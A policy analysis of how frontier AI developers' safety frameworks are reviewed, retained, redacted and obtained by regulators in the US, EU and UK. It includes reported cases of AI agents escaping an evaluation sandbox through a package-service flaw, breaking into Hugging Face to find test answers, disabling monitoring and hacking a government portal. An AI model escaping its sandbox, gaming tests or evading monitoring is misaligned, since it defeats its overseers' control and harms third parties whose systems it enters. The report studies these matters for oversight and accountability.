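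Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. People working on the review and their managers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The company does not rule out paying a reviewer, but it does exclude teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

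Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. In July, Anthropic clarified that it may divide the report among several reviewers, provided that each part goes to at least one. This makes it easier to find the right specialists, but it could mean that no outsider reads the whole argument.

METR's work on the February report was voluntary, so the terms for a compulsory review did not bind Anthropic. Comparing that work with those terms still gives some idea of how far practice has progressed.

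| Term for a full review | METR's review of the February report |
|---|---|
| At least one outside reviewer sees each section | METR reviewed the section on automated research, but not the two on chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | METR began on 6 March and METR (2026) published on 8 May, 63 days later |
| The reviewer assesses the redactions | Anthropic put none to METR, and METR did not assess what Anthropic had left unpublished |
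| The reviewer may publish anything that is not confidential | Anthropic could veto the review, but did not |

The veto is the clearest gap. Under its own policy, Anthropic could not keep that right in a compulsory review.

The duty to commission a review does not appear to have applied yet. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page report revealed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic estimated that its research was moving at less than twice its earlier speed, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, and it did not consider the threshold crossed.

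The trust could have requested a review anyway but had not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought it should at least request one next time. He praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing a lot of alarming information but found several of its claims hard for an outsider to evaluate.

Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the August report, and Claude read a redacted account of one incident. Claude may well be able to spot a weak argument, but it is not an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and the report is partly about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

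In its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic went further than the policy required by promising to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. For reports on less capable models, this kind of review still happens only if Anthropic or the trust wants one. When Anthropic revised the research threshold in April and July, it also changed the point at which outside review becomes compulsory.

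### Audits required or promised elsewhere

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Under SB 315, an auditor will see the unredacted documents each year, but its job is to check compliance with the law, so a company with a vague framework could pass without showing that its models are safe.

Lawmakers removed the audit duties from the RAISE Act and SB 53, but two other Californian bills dealt with auditors. A 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let people report an auditor's misconduct. SB 53 does not require audits, so this registry would do little for safety frameworks until another law required them.

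In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", empower an internal team to run them and have an external auditor evaluate both, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An independent committee of each company's board evaluates the auditor's reports. Cato mentions no duty to publish those reports or send them to the government. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its promises, but only if it learned of the breach.

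Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate promise that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could look at records and question engineers as problems arose, whereas METR had to send questions and wait for answers. The public would gain much less if the evaluators could report only to the companies.

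The arrangements differ most in who gets to read what the reviewer found.

| Scheme | Status | Who chooses the reviewer | Who receives the unredacted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary; compulsory review not yet triggered | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic; the public gets the review without confidential details |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, which publishes a version it may redact |
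| California SB 813 | 2025 draft | The developer, from approved bodies | The certifying body |
| California AB 1405 | 2025 draft | The bill registers auditors but orders no audits | Depends on the law that orders the audit |
| RAISE Act | Audit duty removed before passage | Nobody | Nobody, since there is no audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | A committee of the company's board |
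| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Depends on each company's terms | The evaluators; anyone else depends on each company's terms |

Under the accord, the directors may be the only people outside management who read a critical report. They can act on it, but they also have a duty to the company whose reputation it would damage. In Illinois, the public at least gets a document it can check for gaps.

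### Dependence, access and expertise

A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR disclosed no payment in either of its sabotage reviews, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation. Still, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and Anthropic let it. Anthropic's veto makes this less reassuring, because the public would not see a review that Anthropic had blocked. But Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if METR had announced one and then published nothing.

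Companies can also choose a lenient reviewer from the start. Cato defends letting companies pick their own auditors under the accord, because government licensing can be slow and rigid. But it asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect the company from legal action. If it did, companies would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

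The objection about access is harder to answer. GovAI thinks Anthropic's Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. METR had one interview in 2025, and in 2026 it received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five survey respondents. An outsider who sees only what a company chooses to show can find contradictions in it, as METR did, but may never learn about a test nobody mentioned.

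As a partial remedy, METR asked Anthropic in 2025 to let employees read the company's answers to its list of assumptions, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no complaints of noncompliance related to sabotage. Both checks work only if employees feel safe enough to speak up.

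Few organisations can do this work. Anthropic concedes in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. METR lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields. Ziosi and colleagues conclude in their Carnegie report that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

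Guaranteed demand might help, since a firm is more likely to train specialists if it knows that developers must hire auditors every year. The Illinois law could have that effect, but it might mostly produce auditors who are good at checking whether a company does what its documents say. They would need a different kind of expertise to notice, for example, that a survey's lowest answer allows for a 49% chance.

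## Who keeps the unredacted copy and which officials may read it

A reviewer such as METR reads a company's full text once, by agreement. An official who becomes suspicious of a redaction two years later needs the full text to still exist and some power to obtain it. Laws and codes provide for this in two ways. Either the developer keeps the full text and an official has to ask for it, or the developer gives the government access even if no one suspects a problem.

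Suppose a company redacts the test score at which it would halt a release. In California, the score stays in the company's files until an official seeks it, and the official has to decide whether to do so from the redacted public version alone. If the company has signed the EU Code, the AI Office should already have the score.

### When the developer keeps the full text

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and would have let the attorney general ask for it.

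The first version of the State of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used almost the same period and required developers to keep the dates of any revisions. A developer could have redacted trade secrets from the protocol it published and would have sent that redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either could then have asked for the full text, including the trade secrets, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law".

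That version would also have required developers to keep their test results for the same period, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The right to read on request applied only to the protocol, but if the attorney general had also obtained the test results, an official could have compared a company's rule with the data the company used to apply it.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is much weaker on both points. Its redaction clause requires a developer to "retain the unredacted information for five years" but gives no official a right to inspect it. The duty covers only what the developer removed from a published document, and the statute has no separate rule on keeping raw test results.

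It also doesn't specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a company that published a redacted framework in January 2026 could destroy the redacted text in January 2031, even if customers were still using the model. New York's first version would have required a company to keep the protocol for at least eleven years if the model was in use for six.

SB 53 also does not list destroying the unredacted text too early among the violations that can lead to a fine. The attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The attorney general could argue that a redacted document complies with the law only while the company keeps the original, but a court might not agree. New York's first version attached penalties to every duty in the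 section, including retention, and let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance.

New York then adopted California's approach. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the unredacted copy to be kept for five years and removes the attorney general's right to read the full protocol. The law firm Wiley's summary of the final law, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, doesn't list that right either.

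New York could still restore some access without passing another law. The amendment lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider requiring "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", but it doesn't specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies. If companies only had to send the published version, officials would get nothing they couldn't already download.

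The office will know whom to ask because each large developer must name three contacts. One of them is responsible for receiving government inquiries, but the law doesn't require that person to produce a document. Large developers will pay for the office through an assessment that, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, was not in earlier versions of the bill or in California's law.

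### Illinois and the redacted audit report

Illinois's SB 315 has the same five-year rule and also names no official who may inspect the full framework. Its auditor reads everything, and the state may receive the auditor's full findings. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists "full reports shared" with the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

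The Act itself provides for less. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer must send both offices a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The offices may also request access to the report, but the Act again lets the developer redact it on the same grounds as a public document. A request therefore seems to add little to what they already have.

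The developer keeps the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Read literally, the period continues while the company has any frontier model in use, so it could last much longer than the retention period for the audited framework. After five years, an investigator might find a full audit report that discusses framework passages the company no longer has to keep.

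Elsewhere, the Act exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit report from public records requests if officials have one. The legislature evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain a copy. The company could volunteer it, or officials could use investigative powers from another law.

### Obtaining the text through an investigation

An attorney general can seek the full text by subpoena even without a right to inspect it. California's Government Code allows the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, to subpoena documents when investigating matters within their jurisdiction, without first proving a violation. If a company refuses, they can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company can object that the demand is too broad or irrelevant. New York's attorney general can also issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business.

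A subpoena is still a poor substitute for a right of access, which would let an official read every company's framework once a year and check whether the redactions looked reasonable. A subpoena is normally part of an investigation, which takes lawyers' time and could alarm the company's investors. An attorney general would probably issue one only after something had gone wrong, when the framework is less useful.

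Officials may also learn about redacted material from employees. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from giving information to the attorney general. It protects those who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents and who have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An unnecessary redaction would violate the law, so an employee who had read the full text could presumably report what the company had removed. The state can't plan its supervision around such reports, though, because it has to wait for somebody to come forward.

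### When the AI Office gets access automatically

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, so the AI Office should be able to read the full text about a week before release.

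The Code refers to "access" rather than a copy, so a company might be able to meet the duty by letting officials read the document on a system it controls. This would leave fewer copies that could leak. Officials would then depend on the company to keep the document available and unchanged, unless they saved their own record of it.

Companies also give the AI Office their model reports by the time they place the model on the market, and may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it. The Code's rule on access to frameworks doesn't mention the annual assessment in which a company lists its own failures to follow its framework. The AI Office may have to ask for that assessment, although it could be the more revealing document.

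Signatories must also keep detailed records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after placing a model on the market, and supply them if the AI Office asks. Under the European system, officials get the framework and model report automatically, but the company keeps most of the supporting evidence until they request it.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. For companies that haven't signed, and for anything the Code doesn't cover, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself.

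One advantage of automatic access over access on request is that the official doesn't need to know that something is missing. But the Code can't ensure that the AI Office has enough specialists to read what arrives and notice, for example, that a company's biological threshold is too high.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

California, New York and Illinois automatically receive some documents, including confidential summaries of risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to a different schedule.

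Officials receive a summary of each assessment, but not the assessment itself or the test data. SB 53 does not expressly allow the Office of Emergency Services to demand the underlying report, even if a summary mentions that a model tried to disable its monitoring.

The duty also applies only to "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that made none in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, so a long period without summaries might suggest that it was not following the framework, but an official would notice this only by comparing the summaries with the framework.

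California's Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". The statute doesn't specify who has such a need. Presumably it includes a biological weapons expert who has to interpret a result, but not an official who is merely curious about a company.

The limits may also keep the summaries from the attorney general, who enforces the law. SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but it doesn't list internal-use summaries. The attorney general might still qualify as someone who needs to know, but the law doesn't settle this. If officials read the need-to-know rule strictly, the office that receives the summaries could hold evidence that a company had broken its framework,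 and the attorney general might never see it.

New York deals with this better. Its office may share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The office need only take "reasonable" precautions and limit access to "authorized" personnel, so it has more freedom to decide who reads them. Illinois uses California's stricter wording but applies it to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency, which implies that both may hold the summaries.

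The public will learn almost nothing from the Californian filings. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but it need not include the internal-use summaries. The equivalent reports in New York and Illinois, which start in 2028 and 2029, must also contain any information the responsible office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That could include a general finding from the summaries, such as a rise in models' attempts to avoid monitoring, if it doesn't reveal protected details.

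### Public records requests

Once a government holds a report, somebody may ask to see it. SB 53 exempts three kinds of report from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from employees. The state's justification, given in the statute's findings, is that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

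A full framework that the attorney general obtained from a company is not in one of the three exempt categories. SB 1047 would have expressly exempted a protocol that a company disclosed to the attorney general, but SB 53 dropped both that exemption and the attorney general's right of access. The omission makes sense if nobody expected the state to hold the full text, but if the state ever does, it is less clear whether the text would be exempt.

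General law would probably protect most of the document. The Public Records Act has an exemption for the attorney general's investigative files and also recognises legal privileges, including one for trade secrets. The Government Code separately forbids officials from disclosing confidential business information that they obtained by subpoena, with exceptions such as testimony in court. The result could therefore depend on how the framework reached the state:

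- If an employee included the missing text in a protected report, SB 53's own exemption should cover it.
- If the attorney general subpoenaed it, the rules on investigations would apply.
- If the company handed it over voluntarily outside an investigation, the state would have to rely on more general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

The company's position is weakest in the third case. A paragraph it redacted for public safety might not be a trade secret, so officials would need another reason to withhold it. California lets agencies withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure, but a judge could disagree with the agency. Even a company willing to cooperate informally might reasonably ask for a subpoena first.

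An exemption lets an agency refuse a request for a record, but doesn't by itself forbid the agency from publishing it. It also doesn't keep evidence secret if the attorney general sues, so the company would have to ask the court to seal the relevant pages.

New York's first version would have let officials demand the full protocol but had no specific public records exemption for it. A company would have had to rely on the state's general exemption for trade secrets and similar commercial information. The amended law exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, but it appears to cite the wrong section for the assessments, referring to section 1421 when the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law has that duty in the section that corresponds to 1421, so New York probably copied the reference without changing it. A court would be unlikely to order disclosure because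 of the mistake, but the legislature should correct it.

If New York's office later required companies to send it their full frameworks, neither exemption would cover them. A regulation might not be enough to add a third exemption, because under the state's freedom of information law, specific exemptions come from statutes. Illinois exempts more kinds of documents, including full audit reports and auditors' working papers, but not full frameworks.

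In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Anyone in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A developer can therefore be more certain that its documents will stay confidential in the EU than in California, even though it has to show EU officials more.

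### Protecting the government's copy

Legal confidentiality doesn't prevent theft, so a company that spends heavily on protecting its security plans may be reluctant to send them to an agency with weaker systems. A government that collects the same document from every developer also creates a more attractive target than any single company's file, because an intruder could compare the companies' safeguards and attack the company with the weakest.

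WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that a cyberattack hobbled the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 and forced it to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not identified them. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Work and Pensions has no obvious role in AI safety, so the attack is weak evidence of how well any regulator protects developers' documents, but it does make a company's worry about government security harder to dismiss as an excuse.

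The state laws contain few specific protections. California's SB 53 requires precautions against unauthorised access to the internal-use summaries, but sets no technical standard, such as encryption or storage on a separate network. It also sets no date for deleting the summaries and doesn't require the state to warn a developer if its filing is stolen. The required precautions don't cover a full framework that the attorney general obtains, although other state rules on information security might.

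The AI Act is more demanding. Under Article 78, authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary for their work, must have adequate cybersecurity measures and must delete the information once they no longer need it. A developer could therefore cite Article 78 in a complaint if the AI Office kept sensitive files indefinitely. The cybersecurity measures might not stop a foreign intelligence service, however.

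Collecting less information is the simplest protection against theft. A stolen summary that mentions "an attempt to disable monitoring" would help an attacker much less than the full report on how the model did it. California's decision to leave the full framework with the company has the same benefit, because no one can steal it from the state. But it also leaves the evidence with the company, which has the strongest reason to get rid of it.

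Officials could avoid some of this conflict by reading the full text without taking it away. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and lets them restrict the auditors' notes and copies, but none of the state laws provides for similar visits by officials. With a right to inspect on site, an official could check a redacted threshold and record only whether the company's justification was accurate. The company would need to preserve the exact version the official saw. It could perhaps give the official a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.

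### What the UK can demand

The UK has neither arrangement. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, AISI's American counterpart received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. But AISI has no legal power to obtain a framework, a model report or a model.

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Companies' voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to models before release or that incidents will be disclosed, and it does not settle what happens if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.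 The Joint Committee on Human Rights had made a similar point in September in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adding that regulators could not test AI systems before release or prevent their release.

UK officials can therefore ask for an unredacted framework, and a company can refuse without breaking any law on frontier AI. Other regulators can demand documents for their own purposes. For example, the Information Commissioner can require information when checking how a company handles personal data. That might produce some of a developer's records, but the Commissioner could not use this power to examine a threshold for biological weapons.

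OpenAI and Anthropic have told MPs how they would respond if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them of a dangerous model, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report on evidence to the Commons committee. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would check the warning immediately and could pause training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Neither promise, as reported, includes giving officials the documents they might need to find that evidence, so a company could keep its promise and still decide what AISI was able to discover.

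The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Keeping AISI separate has some merit, because companies may be more open with scientists who can't penalise them. That advantage could disappear if AISI had to pass what it learned to the regulator.

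Burnham's proposals on 30 November also included transparency from developers and independent assessment, but he was still asking companies to cooperate. Any documents they give AISI would come under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and national security.

### The regimes compared

The table covers the full framework or protocol, except where an entry mentions another document. "None named" means the frontier AI law gives no official an express right to read it, although an attorney general may be able to subpoena it.

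| Regime | Who keeps the full text, and for how long | Which officials may read it | Redactions in the officials' version | Public records exemption for the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, while the model is available plus five years | Attorney general, on request | None | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Developer, while the model is deployed plus five years | Attorney general and homeland security division, on request | Only those required by federal law | None specific |
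| SB 53 | Developer keeps the redacted information for five years | None named | No rule | None specific |
| RAISE Act as amended | Developer keeps the redacted information for five years | None named; the new office could require companies to send frameworks | No rule yet | None specific |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer keeps the redacted information for five years; audit report for deployment plus five years | None named; officials receive the redacted audit report | Audit report: same grounds as for the public | Covers the full audit report, but not the framework |
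| EU Code and AI Act | Developer, with supporting records kept for at least ten years | AI Office, within five business days of confirmation; other information on request | None in the framework; national security only in model reports | General exceptions for public security and commercial interests |
| UK | No rule | None, unless the company agrees | Whatever the company chooses | General exemptions, including for information given in confidence |

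## What regulators obtained when they asked

No official is publicly known to have obtained, challenged, leaked or published the unredacted text of a frontier AI framework. Most of the requests that became public in 2026 were for records of the July break-in at Hugging Face and of how OpenAI had supervised the tests that led to it. California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it, among other things, of giving his office very little.

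| Date in 2026 | Who asked, and how | What they wanted | Known response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 42 attorneys general, by a subpoena sent through New York's | Records on consumer matters, including company policies | A public promise to engage constructively; no documents reported | No outcome reported |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's, by letter | Preservation of records on the break-in and on the safety of evaluations | None public | Alabama's subpoena |
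| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general, by subpoena | Answers and documents under 16 headings, without masking | A promise to share a technical report; nothing else public | No outcome reported |
| Confirmed 30 September | Federal Trade Commission, by an industry-wide inquiry | Information on dangers to consumers | None public | No outcome reported |
| 30 September | California's attorney general, by subpoena | Information on cybersecurity incidents and risks | Public material and redacted communications, according to the state | The suit of 16 November |

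### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models had worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers. They broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods.

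About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own test, and announced its role on 21 July.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. KQED's reasons are that the reporting duty covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is stronger, because nobody was hurt and no estimate of the damage approaches $1 billion. But the exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.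 If the models had also deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company might have had to report it.

With no clear duty to report, officials had to ask.

### The letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena

The first request about the break-in came on 3 August, when 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. In the letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked OpenAI only to preserve information, although news reports have described them as seeking it. They listed 11 categories of material, including any "policy, procedure, practice, protocol, or oversight" meant to keep evaluations safe. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for losing the records if a lawsuit followed.

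That warning may protect internal safety documents better than SB 53 does. The statute's retention rule covers only text removed from a published document, while the letter covered drafts, internal procedures and employees' complaints, whether or not OpenAI had published a version of them.

The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it ran them responsibly. They asked it to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

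Alabama first asked OpenAI to keep records, then demanded them in a subpoena of 20 August under the state's consumer protection law, with a deadline of 14 September. Request 14 of the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is the nearest thing to a public demand for a company's full safety rules. It covers all materials on any policy or protocol "to ensure the safety of any evaluation of OpenAI models", including materials about concerns that such rules were lacking.

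The instructions deal with several ways in which a company might give an incomplete answer:

- OpenAI must produce the current version of each document and every earlier one.
- If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when and why.
- OpenAI may not mask any part of a document, except to protect communications with its lawyers or their work for a case, and it must log each of those redactions.

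SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Alabama's exceptions include none of these grounds, but OpenAI could still ask a court to limit the demand or protect its secrets.

Even so, Alabama's request would not necessarily produce a full framework. It covers rules for running an evaluation safely, such as how to isolate a model and who monitors it, whereas a framework mostly explains what the results mean and which safeguards they require. OpenAI's internal incident response plan would probably fall within the request, but a pass mark for a biology test might not.

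The scope of the subpoena could also be challenged. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents, and that the document states no penalty. It also highlights a request for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. Those employees could tell investigators what to look for in the documents, but some might hesitate to raise concerns in future if they expected a government to ask for their names.

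OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings. It has since published a technical report and a separate independent one. Neither side appears to have disclosed what else Alabama received or whether OpenAI contested the subpoena.

### California's investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He already had some influence over OpenAI, because in 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety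 and security. It is not publicly known whether he used that agreement to request documents.

The California Attorney General served the subpoena on 30 September. The next day, his office announced it as part of a broader inquiry into "cybersecurity incidents and risks" involving OpenAI and its models. The office also said it was ready to enforce two laws, one on companion chatbots for children and one on toys with chatbots, once they took effect, but it did not mention SB 53.

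A subpoena compels a company to provide information but is not a finding that it broke the law (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). OpenAI said it looked forward to giving the California attorney general's office information about the incident and the steps it had taken since (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

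### What OpenAI handed over

Bonta sued 47 days later. According to The Vanguard USA, which relays a CyberScoop report, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Those communications contained high-level descriptions of selected security incidents.

The redacted documents were therefore messages OpenAI had sent to people outside the company about incidents, not copies of its framework. SB 53's redaction rules do not cover such messages, and the reported dispute is not over whether California may read the unredacted framework.

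OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be minor. The attorney general's office says it can't judge how serious they are because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

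OpenAI denies stonewalling. It said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, Myrow reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. In response, the state cites a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

Both accounts of the company's cooperation could be true, since OpenAI may have given several briefings and still produced few documents. In a briefing, though, the company chooses what to present, and officials have little to check it against. Logs and internal messages would let them test the claim that no other incident was as severe. Forty-seven days is a short time to search for records of more than 80 incidents, but a lack of time would not explain why OpenAI redacted the records it did provide.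 The grounds for those redactions have not been reported.

### The suit of 16 November

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and for-profit arms. The complaint reserves places for 100 defendants the state has yet to name, and it makes two claims.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

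Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. The press accounts of the complaint do not mention the state doing so.

Bonta had practical reasons to rely on older laws. He would have struggled to show that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in, or that OpenAI broke its framework, in which it promises only that its processes cover internal models "in some cases". SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk looks more useful, but a company has a defense if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety in general, so the state does not have to connect each one to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

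The older law carries smaller fines. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The other remedies probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. The state has asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

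Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report OpenAI published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could conclude that candour is risky. But the state also alleges that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" has hidden the true extent of its violations, so they might conclude that withholding information is risky too.

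OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published detailed reports, and would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

None of the allegations has been tested in court. Bonta repeated them in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court appears to have ruled on them by early December.

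The suit may produce more documents than the subpoena did. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The state could use it to ask for OpenAI's internal rules on testing, and a judge could rule on any dispute over redactions. But OpenAI would probably ask the court to keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public saw anything.

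### Inquiries beyond California

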